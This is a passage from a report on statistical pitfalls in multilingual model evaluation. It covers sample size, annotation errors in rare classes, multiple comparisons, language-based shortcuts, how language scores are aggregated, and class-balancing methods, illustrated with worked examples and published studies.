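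Even large tests can fail to separate models with similar scores. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between five open models on four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 11 of them, the test was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included every gap of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was also too small to detect four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten with that power. The models may still differ in quality, but such tests would often miss gaps of those sizes. Pairing, where both models answer the same questions, reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across the 40 comparisons, relative to separate samples.

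Multilingual tests are often much smaller. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) criticises the evaluation of multilingual text generation for a lack of scientific rigour. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, the paper found that many tests have fewer than 500 prompts per language and that few researchers report significance tests. In a test of 500 items, a class with 3% prevalence would have 15, and a recall of 12 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%.

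*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) concludes that 250 items per language are enough for reliable results. The researchers drew random subsets of 10 to 500 items and saw accuracy settle between 250 and 500. That evidence is weak, because a subset containing most of the full set will get nearly the same score as the full set. With 250 items and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 12 points wide. Even if 250 items were enough to measure overall accuracy, measuring accuracy on a rare class would require 250 items from that class.

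Adding up items across languages can also overstate the size of a test. MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 problems in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language tends to fail it in others. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error, was 1.88 times as large once he accounted for this correlation. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

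### Wrong labels in a rare class

Everything so far assumes that the gold labels are right. Suppose that annotators in language B recognise all 30 hateful posts but also label 1% of the 970 neutral posts hateful by mistake. That adds about 10 posts to the 30, so about a quarter of the "hateful" class is neutral. A perfect model, which labels those 10 posts neutral, has a measured recall of 30 / 39.7, or 76%.

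The same error rate affects language A far less, because 1% of its 700 neutral posts adds 7 to a class of 300. The table shows the measured recall of a perfect model and of the invented model, which has a true recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Prevalence of "hateful" | Share of the "hateful" class that is wrong | Perfect model | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (language A) | 2% | 98% | 78% |
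| 3% (language B) | 24% | 76% | 63% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.3% | 77% | 23% | 26% |

At 0.3% prevalence, the hypothetical model scores higher than the perfect one because it flags some of the neutral posts that the annotators also flagged by mistake. Annotators' false positives make a rare class look more common than it is, just as a classifier's do, and Collot and colleagues apply their formula for measured prevalence to both.

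An error rate of 1% is not unusual. If three annotators each mislabel 5% of neutral posts, and their mistakes are independent, the majority label is still wrong for 0.7% of neutral posts. In practice, annotators often mislabel the same sarcastic or ambiguous posts, which makes the majority label less reliable. Annotators also agreed much less in some AfriHate languages than in others. Models may make the same mistakes as annotators, and wrongly flagging the posts that annotators mislabelled raises a model's measured recall.

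Collecting more posts does not solve this, because the share of mislabelled posts in the class stays the same and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Checking the posts labelled hateful a second time is more useful and, for a rare class, takes little work. In language B, it would mean rereading about 40 posts instead of 1,000, although it would miss hateful posts that the annotators had labelled neutral.

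### Many cells at once

A benchmark with 10 classes in 20 languages has 200 class-language cells, each with its own recall estimate. Suppose that every cell has 30 items and a true recall of 80%. By chance, about two cells would show a recall of 60% or less, and about two would show 97% or more. A reader who looked at these extremes would mistake chance variation for a "worst" language and a "best" class. If each estimate had a 95% interval, about ten of the 200 intervals would miss the true value.

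The same happens when a tester compares two models in every cell. If the models are equally good, about ten of the 200 comparisons will come out as significant at the 5% level. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each test is then stricter and needs more items. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons takes 2.11 times as many. By the same formula, 200 comparisons take about 2.6 times as many, which raises the 290 hateful posts per model to about 750, or 25,000 posts per language at 3% prevalence. Holm's method never requires more items than Bonferroni's and often requires fewer. A team can also choose a few comparisons before seeing any results and correct only for those, or use methods that draw on data from other languages to estimate each language's result.

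*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents, reports how much such a correction reduces sensitivity. It compares 37 models, or 666 pairs, using 100 simulated respondents each. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correction for all 666 pairs. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about three times as many respondents.

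## Can a model score well by recognising the language instead of the content?

It can, if the mix of classes differs between languages and the tester pools the languages into one score. For example, if the label "hateful" is common in one language and rare in another, a post's language helps to predict its label. A model can learn this in training and use it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answers in a dataset but has nothing to do with the task.

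### A rule that looks only at the language

Two more invented languages, C and D, have 1,000 posts each. In C, 600 posts are hateful, and in D, 100 are. A rule that labels every post in C hateful and every post in D neutral gets 600 + 900 = 1,500 of the 2,000 posts right.

| Score of the language-only rule | Language C | Language D | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| F1 for "hateful" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.71 |
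| F1 for "neutral" | 0 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The pooled macro-F1 is 0.74, but the average of the two within-language macro-F1 scores is 0.42. The rule never finds a neutral post in C or a hateful one in D. Pooling hides both failures, because the neutral posts from D compensate for those missed in C. Balanced accuracy and kappa, computed on the pooled posts, don't reveal the problem either. They expose a rule that ignores the text, but this rule uses the text to identify the language.

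Recognising only the language can also raise a model's score when the same class is the majority in both languages. For example, 30% of posts in A and 3% of posts in B are hateful. Flagging every post in A and none in B gives a pooled macro-F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for labelling every post neutral. A detector that gave every post in A the same high score and every post in B the same low score would have a pooled AUROC of 0.75, although it couldn't distinguish hateful from neutral posts within either language.

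Trained models rarely follow such a crude rule and are more likely to combine the language with the content. We can describe this with Bayes' rule, where the odds that a post is hateful are the odds for its language multiplied by the strength of the evidence in its text. Suppose some wording is three times as common in hateful posts as in neutral ones. The odds that a post with this wording is hateful are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 in C, a probability of 82%, and 0.11 × 3 = 0.33 in D, a probability of 25%. The model would label the same wording hateful in C and neutral in D.

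Whether this is a mistake depends on where the prevalences come from. If hate speech really is that much more common in C, and stays so, the model is making the best use of the available information. But if the gap comes from how a team collected its posts, the model has learned an effect of the sampling. A model that learned the class mix of AfriHate's Twi tweets, few of which are neutral, would flag far too many ordinary Twi tweets.

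### The language-only baseline in real datasets

A tester can measure how well the shortcut works by scoring a rule that gives every item the most common label in its language. *FRaN-X* (2025), which assigns roles such as "Victim" or "Foreign Adversary", includes a similar baseline, which always predicts the most frequent training labels for the language. The paper calls this baseline a strong competitor whenever a few labels dominate.

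It is easy to calculate from published counts how much a model gains by choosing one answer per language instead of one answer for all languages. The shares of AfriHate's three classes vary widely between languages. So do the shares of the two classes in a newer competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026). Its 110,000 texts in 22 languages are labelled for whether they express polarization, meaning sharp hostility between social or political groups. The share of polarized texts runs from 11% in Hausa to 91% in Khmer.

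| Dataset | Accuracy, one answer for all languages | Accuracy, most common label per language | Macro-F1 of that rule, pooled | Macro-F1 of that rule, within each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented languages C and D | 65% | 75% | 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.47 |
| AfriHate | 41% | 53% | 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| SemEval-2026 Task 9 | 53% | 64% | 0.63 | 0.33 to 0.48 |

The last two rows use the full datasets, so the figures for the test sets may differ somewhat. In both rows, a model that recognised only the language would get a pooled score above 0.5.

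Naseem and colleagues scored each language separately, which removes most of this advantage. The winning scores for detecting polarization ranged from 0.73 in Italian to 0.93 in Chinese, far above what the language-only rule can reach. The class mix still affects scores, however, because most teams tuned their decision thresholds by label or by language. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, trained separate models for each language and gained 2% to 4% in F1 by giving each language its own threshold. A tuned threshold suits the class mix of the data used to choose it, which depends partly on how the organisers collected the texts. They drew some, including Burmese, Polish and Chinese ones, from older datasets of toxic or hateful posts. On posts with a different mix, the tuned threshold could do worse than the default.

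### The controlled experiment

Jung and van der Plas tested whether models learn the shortcut, using the skewed training data introduced at the start of this report. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models from around 2019 that are much smaller than today's chat models. One task was XNLI in French and English, and the other was predicting the one-to-five star ratings of Amazon reviews in six languages.

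Each task had two training sets of the same size, with as many items in common as possible. In the balanced set, every language had the same mix of labels. In the skewed set, the totals per language and per label stayed equal, but a third of the French, Spanish and Japanese reviews had five stars and one in 15 had one star. The proportions were reversed for the German, English and Chinese reviews.

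The experiment depends on its test sets being balanced. A rule that uses only the language can get 50% of the skewed XNLI training pairs right instead of 33%, and 33% of the skewed reviews instead of 20%. This advantage disappears on the balanced tests, so relying on language can only lower accuracy there. On a test with the same skew as the training data, it could have raised the score.

| Test accuracy | mBERT, XNLI | mBERT, reviews | XLM-R, XNLI | XLM-R, reviews |
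|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training set | 0.810 | 0.580 | 0.829 | 0.596 |
| Skewed training set | 0.783 | 0.556 | 0.812 | 0.586 |
| Skewed, with weights per language | 0.795 | 0.569 | 0.828 | 0.594 |

The skewed set gave lower accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.7 points. These losses are small, and the paper reports only one result per setup, so differences between training runs may account for part of them.

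The predictions are better evidence of the shortcut. Each XNLI label is correct for a third of the test pairs in each language, but mBERT labelled 41% of the English pairs as contradictions and only 28% of the French ones. This 13-point gap is in the same direction as the 33-point gap in the training data. For the reviews, the model predicted one star for 27% of the German, English and Chinese texts and 14% of the others, a 13-point gap that is half the size of the one in the training data. The model had learned a weaker version of the skew, as the Bayes' rule example would suggest.

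Jung and van der Plas then trained a simple classifier to predict the language of a text from the vector, or list of numbers, that the fine-tuned model computes for it. They found that skewed training made the model separate the languages more sharply. With mBERT, the classifier's accuracy on the XNLI test texts was 0.615 after balanced training and 0.928 after skewed training. On the reviews, it was 0.613 and 0.847. Accuracy was also higher after skewed training on Wikipedia articles, which are unrelated to either task.

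They also estimated how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to a prediction by masking it and recording how the predicted probability changed. Tokens that had almost no effect after balanced training now pushed the prediction towards whichever label was common in their language. An uninformative French word, for instance, had become weak evidence of entailment. Informative tokens had less effect than they did after balanced training.

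Later work suggests that this effect is not limited to two old models. In the Google DeepMind paper *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial languages, using facts such as where a person was born. They propose that a model separates its languages when language is both informative (it helps to predict the answer) and extractable (it is easy to recognise). To test the first condition, they added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. One version evened out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages, and the other put the new facts in the language where that city or year was already more common. Models trained on the uneven version were consistently the worst at recalling in one language what they had learned in the other. These models have only about 2 million parameters and the task is not classification,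 but the explanation fits the XNLI result.

### Weights per language

The remedy that Jung and van der Plas propose changes how much each training item counts. Ordinary class weights make rare classes count more, but in the skewed XNLI set all classes have equal totals, so the ordinary weights would all be 1. They therefore compute a weight for each combination of class and language:

weight = items in the language / (number of classes × items of that class in that language).

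In language C, hateful posts get a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 600) = 0.83 and neutral ones 1.25. In language D, hateful posts get 5 and neutral ones 0.56. After weighting, each class has a total weight of 500 in each language, so the language-only rule is right for exactly half of the total weight, which is no better than chance.

The weights recovered about half of the lost accuracy for mBERT and most of it for XLM-R. They also made the language harder to identify from the vectors in every case except XLM-R on the review texts, where it became slightly easier (0.412 with the weights, 0.381 without).

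The formula becomes unreliable when a cell is very small. AfriHate has at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets for training and development, out of about 4,060, so each would get a weight of at least 27. A single mislabelled tweet would then count as much as dozens of others. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) used weights this large. For polarization over gender or sexuality, it gave a positive example 42 times the weight of a negative one in English and 48 times in Swahili. Its formula divides the number of negatives by the number of positives, which gives the same ratio between two classes as Jung and van der Plas's formula. Training remained stable, but that doesn't show that the model learned the class well from so few examples.

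When a language has no examples of a category, the weighting formula divides by zero, and no other weight would help because there are no examples to apply it to. A model trained on all the BRIGHTER languages together could learn that English texts never express disgust, and it would lose no points for this on the English test.

### When balancing adds a new cue

In the fact-checking dataset M4FC, a claim's language helps predict its label, because the true claims are mostly in English and Portuguese. Only 5.9% of all claims are true. Geng and colleagues explain that many fact-checking organisations outside the English-speaking world never publish articles about true claims, so the dataset has none in some languages. Accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut, because "false" is the best guess in every language and is right 94% of the time. A ranking score such as AUROC does reveal it. English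 and Portuguese account for 69% of the claims. If all the true claims were in those two languages, a detector that used only the language would have a pooled AUROC of 0.67.

Geng and colleagues therefore made a balanced version. They had GPT-4o write true claims by combining an image's real date, place, people and event, then used these to replace some of the false claims about the same images. True claims rose to 26.0% of the data, and every language now has both true and false claims.

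By these figures, more than three quarters of the true claims in the balanced version are machine-written. In the English-only version, the machine-written claims average 109 characters, against 77 for real claims, and contain more names. A model trained on this data could learn that long claims full of names are true. Geng and colleagues warn about both cues and recommend training only on the original English data and using the other versions only for testing.

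They also checked whether the new cue distorts testing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini, both prompted without fine-tuning, had F1 scores that differed by at most 3 points between the balanced and original English versions. This is reassuring for prompted models, which had no labelled claims to teach them that long claims tend to be true. The check didn't cover fine-tuned models, and because it used only English, it can't reveal a language shortcut.

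### Prompted models

A language model that gets only instructions cannot copy the class mix of a dataset it has never seen, but it may still treat languages differently. The system in *Explain the Flag* (2026), tested with Claude and Llama models, had lower precision on Greek texts than on English or French ones, and the paper concludes that the models flag too much in Greek. That may be right, but precision also falls when hateful texts are rarer, so the false positive rate in each language would be better evidence.

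Few-shot prompts reintroduce the class mix because they include some labelled examples. Models also have access to the language of the text as a cue. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) trained a classifier on about a million sentences to recognise 200 language varieties from a model's internal vectors. It worked well even on the intermediate layers, where one might expect the languages to blend. But a model can represent the language without using it to choose a label.

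The closest test of whether models use such a cue comes from medical imaging. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompts with labelled images of skin lesions or chest X-rays. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied how often the disease appeared in patients with light and dark skin for the lesions, and in men and women for the X-rays. The test images had the same disease rate in both groups, as in Jung and van der Plas's design.

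In most cases the models reproduced the group difference. The gap between the groups in predicted disease reached 30 points for skin lesions but only about 10 for X-rays. The models could identify skin type accurately but were much less accurate at identifying the patient's sex, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. If they are right, models should be especially likely to use language as a cue, since few things about a text are easier to recognise. However, two datasets are weak evidence for that explanation, and all three models date from 2024.

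Equal disease rates in the examples did not always prevent a gap. GPT-4o showed little difference between skin tones without examples, but with balanced skin examples it predicted cancer about 10 points more often for dark skin.

A small class can also distort a prompt when none of the examples come from it. If a tester draws 20 examples at random from language B, where 3% of posts are hateful, the prompt will contain no hateful post 54% of the time. In language A this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts whose examples all had the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less. Larger models may be less affected.

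Balancing the examples in a prompt by using fewer of them can lower a model's scores. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2025), in *Prompt Balance Matters*, asked GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-70B which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence used, in five languages. In German, Spanish, French and Italian, both models scored lowest with prompts that had equally few examples of each sense, although they conclude that uneven examples cause errors outside English. In Spanish, GPT-4o scored 0.60 with these prompts and 0.70 with the most uneven ones. The balanced prompts also had far fewer examples (4 instead of 13 for the word "bank"), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of balance from the effect of having fewer examples.

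None of these studies varied the class mix by language within a single prompt, but the design of Xu and colleagues could easily be adapted to do so. The prompt would contain ten examples from C, six of them hateful, and ten from D, one of them hateful. Researchers would then swap the proportions and rerun the same balanced test. Any change in the share of posts flagged in each language would measure the shortcut directly.

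## What do averages over languages hide?

Scoring each language separately removes most of the reward for recognising the language instead of the content. But people who compare models usually want one number, and different ways of combining the language scores can rank different models first.

### Four ways to combine languages

Of the 1,000 posts in language A, 300 are hateful. A smaller invented language, E, has 100 hateful and 100 neutral posts. In both languages, the model from the running example correctly labels 80% of the hateful posts and 90% of the neutral ones. A more cautious model correctly labels 99% of the neutral posts, but only 70% of the hateful posts in A and 50% in E.

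| | Original model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in A | 0.870 | 0.903 |
| Accuracy in E | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Pool all 1,200 posts | 0.867 | 0.877 |
| Average the two languages | 0.860 | 0.824 |
| Weight by speakers, if A has 90% of them | 0.868 | 0.887 |
| Average the classes, then the languages | 0.850 | 0.795 |

Pooling, averaging the languages and weighting by speakers all combine the same two accuracies:

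score = w × accuracy in A + (1 − w) × accuracy in E.

Pooling gives language A a weight of 0.83, its share of the posts. The language average gives it 0.5, and speaker weighting gives it 0.9. The cautious model leads whenever A's weight is above 0.76, so the winner depends on how much importance we give language A. Pooling sets that weight by how many posts the builders happened to collect in each language. The language average treats the languages equally, but it is noisier, because the 200 posts in language E contribute about 85% of its sampling variance.

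Averaging over classes within each language first changes the language scores. The original model's balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both languages, while the cautious model's is 0.845 in one and 0.745 in the other, so the original model scores higher under any weighting of the languages.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, uses the plain average over languages. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, 79.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 77.5%. But in 36 of the 91 languages another model scored higher than Gemini, although the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The full ranking of models was similar in most languages, and differed most from the overall ranking in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe.

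The same researchers also asked the questions in English translation. GPT-5.5 then had the highest average score, but in 63 languages at least one other model beat it. Its average lead over Gemini was only 0.1 points (71.3% to 71.2%), which makes this less surprising.

A language's score can itself be an average over countries. Romanou and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose on questions about particular Spanish-speaking countries when they asked in Spanish instead of English. The gain was above the Spanish average on questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and below it on questions about Panama and Uruguay.

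### When one model skips a language

Suppose model X scores 0.90 in English, 0.80 in Swahili and 0.40 in Hausa. Model Y scores 0.85 in English and 0.75 in Swahili, and nobody ran it on Hausa. X scores higher in both languages the models were both tested on, but Y has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.70, because its average leaves out Hausa, the hardest language.

| Treatment of the missing score | Model X | Model Y |
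|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores exist | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Use only languages that both models have | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Count the missing score as 0 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Allow any value from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

Using only the shared languages makes the comparison fair, but it drops Hausa, where X is weak. Counting Y's missing score as zero puts X first, even though Y may be good at Hausa. The last row is the least misleading, and it shows that Y needs a score above 0.50 on Hausa to overtake X.

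Models can also skip items without anyone intending it. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), the 44-language predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, scored models both on all questions and on only those where a program could find an answer in the model's output. With English instructions and five worked examples, Qwen2.5-14B scored 61.7% either way. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, gave no readable answer to 9.7% of the questions. It scored 56.6% on all questions and 62.7% on the rest, so dropping the unreadable answers would put it ahead of Qwen.

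### When a reversal is impossible

If both models answer identical items, their accuracy ranking cannot reverse in this way. If models X and Y have accuracies x and y in a language with weight w, the difference between their overall scores is the sum of w × (x − y) over all languages. When X leads in every language, no term is negative, so the sum cannot be negative. This holds for pooling, plain averages and speaker weights, as long as both models get the same weights.

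A reversal therefore requires weights that differ between the models. A missing language creates them, and so do dropped items. Some scores create them even on identical items, and pooled F1 is one of these. Suppose languages G and H each have 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful:

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Language G: hateful posts caught / posts flagged | 90 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Language H: hateful posts caught / posts flagged | 80 / 700 | 10 / 10 |
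| F1 for "hateful" in G | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "hateful" in H | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| F1 on the pooled posts | 0.34 | 0.58 |

V has a higher F1 than W in both languages but a much lower pooled F1. Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the language scores, where each language's weight is the number of posts flagged plus the number that are actually hateful. V flags 700 posts in H, so its worst language gets 80% of the weight, compared with 35% for W. Computing F1 in each language and then averaging avoids this problem.

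### Different subjects in different languages

Comparing two languages is harder than comparing two models, because the languages rarely have the same items. Romanou and colleagues built INCLUDE from local school, university, professional and licensing exams, so its subjects depend on which exams they could find. Their main test set has 22,635 questions. It allows up to 550 per language, 500 on subjects with some regional content and 50 on science and mathematics. The number of questions in five of the languages, with the accuracy of GPT-4o, is:

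| Language | Humanities | Social science | Business | Professional exams | Licence exams | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Hebrew | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 86% |
| Greek | 37 | 133 | 64 | 266 | 0 | 71% |
| Korean | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 69% |
| Basque | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 65% |

On professional exams, GPT-4o scored 65% in Basque, 58% in Greek and 46% in Korean. Basque still appears to be its weakest language because the Basque questions are all from professional exams, while Greek and Korean scores are raised by other subjects, above all social science, where GPT-4o scored 84% and 92%. The Hebrew score mostly reflects licence exams such as driving tests. GPT-4o scored 60% on the 50 Hebrew humanities questions, compared with 88% on Georgian humanities questions.

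When languages share subjects, a tester can recompute their averages with the same mix of subjects. If social science and professional exams each count for half, Greek gets 71% and Korean 69%, almost the same as before. Georgian and Basque have no subject in common, so this calculation is impossible, and the 23-point gap between them could come from the language, the subjects or both. Even a shared subject doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Romanou and colleagues warn that exams differ in difficulty between languages, and sometimes within one.

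A translated test has the same mix of subjects in every language, so the mix can't explain a gap between two languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) translates the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an English exam benchmark with 57 subjects, into 41 other languages. Each language has the same number of questions, so pooling all the questions gives the same accuracy as averaging over languages.

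An equal mix can still be a poor one. Annotators examined 50 questions per subject and found that 28% required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 85% concerned North America or Europe. An average over 42 languages therefore includes many questions about the United States, repeated in each language.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the culturally sensitive questions alone. This ranking differed from the ranking on all annotated questions by an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 for a ranking on the remaining questions. Part of the gap arises because the remaining questions make up 72% of the annotated set, so their ranking will tend to resemble the full one.

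Models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the subject mix, since 82% of these questions are in the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while 45% of the other questions are in science and mathematics. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind in 15 languages, models scored lower on the sensitive questions. Each kind of question is averaged separately, so equalizing their numbers cannot by itself reverse the result. The change must come from differences in the questions, languages or models.

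### Ranks instead of averages

Suppose someone now runs model Y on Hausa and it scores 0.55. Nothing is missing any more, yet the rule still decides the winner:

| Rule | Model X (0.90, 0.80, 0.40) | Model Y (0.85, 0.75, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Worst language | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Languages won | 2 | 1 |

The geometric mean and the worst-language score penalise a model that fails badly in one language. Counting wins ignores the size of the gaps, so X's 15-point loss in Hausa counts the same as a one-point loss. It also gives equal weight to easy tests with high scores and hard tests with low ones, which is useful when a benchmark mixes tasks with different metrics.

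*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung et al., 2025) extends the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark to more than 500 tasks, and its main multilingual version uses 132. It ranks text embedding models by Borda count, a method also used in some elections. On each task, a model gets more points the higher it ranks. The published totals are consistent with giving 12 points to the best of 12 models and 1 to the worst.

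Ranking models by Borda count gives a different order than ranking them by average score. The model multilingual-mpnet-base is sixth with 830 Borda points and an average of 52.0, ahead of multilingual-e5-small, which has 784 points and an average of 55.5. This happens when a model wins many tasks narrowly and loses a few by a wide margin. In the version for Indian languages, for instance, mpnet scored 44 at matching sentences with their translations and e5-small scored 74.

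Enevoldsen and colleagues report two averages. In the average over all tasks, classification has about a third of the weight because it accounts for 43 of the 132 datasets. In the average over eight task categories, it has an eighth, the same as a category with five datasets. The second average leaves out a further category, search with detailed instructions, because few models support it. All models are therefore scored on the same categories, but the score no longer covers that skill. A single multilingual ranking also hides regional differences. GritLM-7B, for example, ranks second overall, first in the version for European languages and fifth in the version for Indian languages.

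Averaging ranks instead of scores does not solve the problem of missing results. In the earlier example, where nobody ran Y on Hausa, suppose that X came first and Y second in both English and Swahili. If four other models beat X in Hausa, X has an average rank of (1 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.3 and Y has (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.0. Y again ranks ahead of X, even though it was not tested on Hausa, the hardest language.

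Ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose X beats Y in two languages and loses in a third. With only these two models, X wins 2 to 1 on Borda points, which give a model one point for each model it beats in each language. Suppose the table also includes two weak models that come last in the first two languages but finish between Y and X in the third. X then has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and Y has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Y moves ahead although neither model's answers have changed.

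### The Slavic languages

How much the rule matters in practice depends on how much data there is to combine. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, took the leaderboard's results for 12 Slavic languages and eight types of task. They treated datasets as repeats of each other if the models' scores on them had a correlation above 0.9. Counting from their tables, the 96 combinations of language and task divide as follows:

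| Evidence | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No dataset | 38 |
| One dataset | 35 |
| Several datasets that repeat each other | 6 |
| At least two distinct datasets | 17 |

Where there were at least two distinct datasets, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues ranked the models by 15 schemes, which combined five decision methods with three ways of weighting the datasets. The schemes agreed almost perfectly, averaging 0.986 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. With a single dataset, every scheme must give the same ranking, which can look like stability. Bulgarian classification, for example, has a clear winner, but only one dataset. These gaps in coverage resemble those in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, where most low-resource languages had tests for only a few types of task. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues conclude that scarce data is a bigger problem than the choice of rule. They add that the voting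 methods other researchers have proposed still ignore overlap between datasets.

Missing results are hard to treat neutrally, even in their own summary score. On each task, the top ten models get from 1 point down to 0.1, and the rest get 0. A model with no result also gets 0, as if it had done badly. The researchers had already removed models from any task where the models had trained on the benchmark data, which left 52 models for retrieval and 103 for multi-label classification. Tenth place earns 0.1 points in both despite the difference in field size, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

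The benchmark also multiplies a model's final score in each language by the share of task types that exist in that language. This doesn't change how models rank within a language, but it does affect comparisons between languages. The best model scores 0.70 in Russian, which has all eight types, and 0.31 in Macedonian, which has four. Without the multiplication, the Macedonian score would be 0.62, so most of the gap comes from missing datasets.

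## Do resampling, reweighting and balanced test sets solve the problem?

These methods solve only part of the problem. Those applied to the training data change the model, while those applied to the test set change only the measurement. Undersampling, for example, can be reasonable in training but misleading in a test.

### Balancing the training data

Suppose a team fine-tunes a detector on 1,000 labelled posts with the same mix as language B, 30 hateful and 970 neutral. It has three simple ways to make the classes count equally:

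| Method | Hateful posts | Neutral posts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | 30, each copied about 32 times | 970 | The model may memorise the copies |
| Undersampling | 30 | 30, drawn at random | 940 labelled posts go to waste |
| Class weights | 30, each counting 16.7 times | 970, each counting 0.52 times | One mislabelled "hateful" post counts as much as 32 neutral ones |

The usual class weight is the number of items divided by (number of classes × items in the class), which gives 1,000 / (2 × 30) = 16.7 for the hateful posts.

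All three methods make the detector more likely to label a post "hateful". Without them, a well-trained detector flags a post only if its wording is at least 32 times as common in hateful posts as in neutral ones, because there are 32 neutral posts for every hateful one. After balancing, it flags any post whose wording is more common in hateful posts than in neutral ones. If some wording is ten times as common in hateful posts, the probability that a post with that wording is hateful is 24% with B's real mix and 91% after balancing. The detector then catches more hateful posts and raises more false alarms, much as it would with a lower threshold. In theory, training on the natural mix is best for accuracy, and full balancing is best for balanced accuracy. The best F1 for "hateful" usually comes from a mix somewhere in between.

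Focal loss adjusts the weight of each post separately. Ordinary training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. Focal loss multiplies this penalty by (1 − p)^γ, usually with γ = 2. A post whose correct label got a probability of 90% then keeps 1% of its penalty, while one whose correct label got 10% keeps 81%. Most neutral posts in B soon become easy, so they stop dominating the training. But mislabelled posts also look difficult, so they keep most of their penalty.

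Henning and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2022, when most text classifiers were fine-tuned models such as BERT. Oversampling usually did better than undersampling in the studies they cover. Two of the team summarised the review in *Methods for addressing class imbalance in deep learning-based natural language processing* (2023), an article for the site AIhub. They expect small to moderate gains from resampling or a new loss function, and report that generating new examples tended to help more. They also warn that results from different papers are hard to compare because the field has no common benchmark for imbalanced tasks.

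The survey also describes an experiment on recognising names in text, in which the large classes had thousands of examples. The model needed at least 25 examples of a small class to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. This fits the AfriHate result for hateful Yorùbá tweets, where a model with at most 50 examples for training and development reached an F1 of 7 out of 100. None of these methods helps a language model that works from instructions alone, since there is no training set to rebalance.

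Copying or reweighting 30 posts gives a model no new information about hate speech. *NaijaHate* looked for new examples instead. It began with 1,607 Nigerian tweets chosen by keyword, trained a model on them and ran it on 100 million others. It then labelled 100 tweets from the top-scoring 10%, added them to the training set and repeated the process 25 times. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained none of the keywords, compared with 72.5% in the new sample. Training on the new sample gave significantly better results on random tweets.

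### Class weights in the emotion competition

Balancing is harder when a text can have several labels, as in the SemEval-2025 emotion competition. Copying a text that expresses a rare emotion also copies any common emotions in it. Several teams therefore changed the loss function instead. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2026), for example, describes a system that used focal loss because surprise and disgust were scarce in its 60,000 training items.

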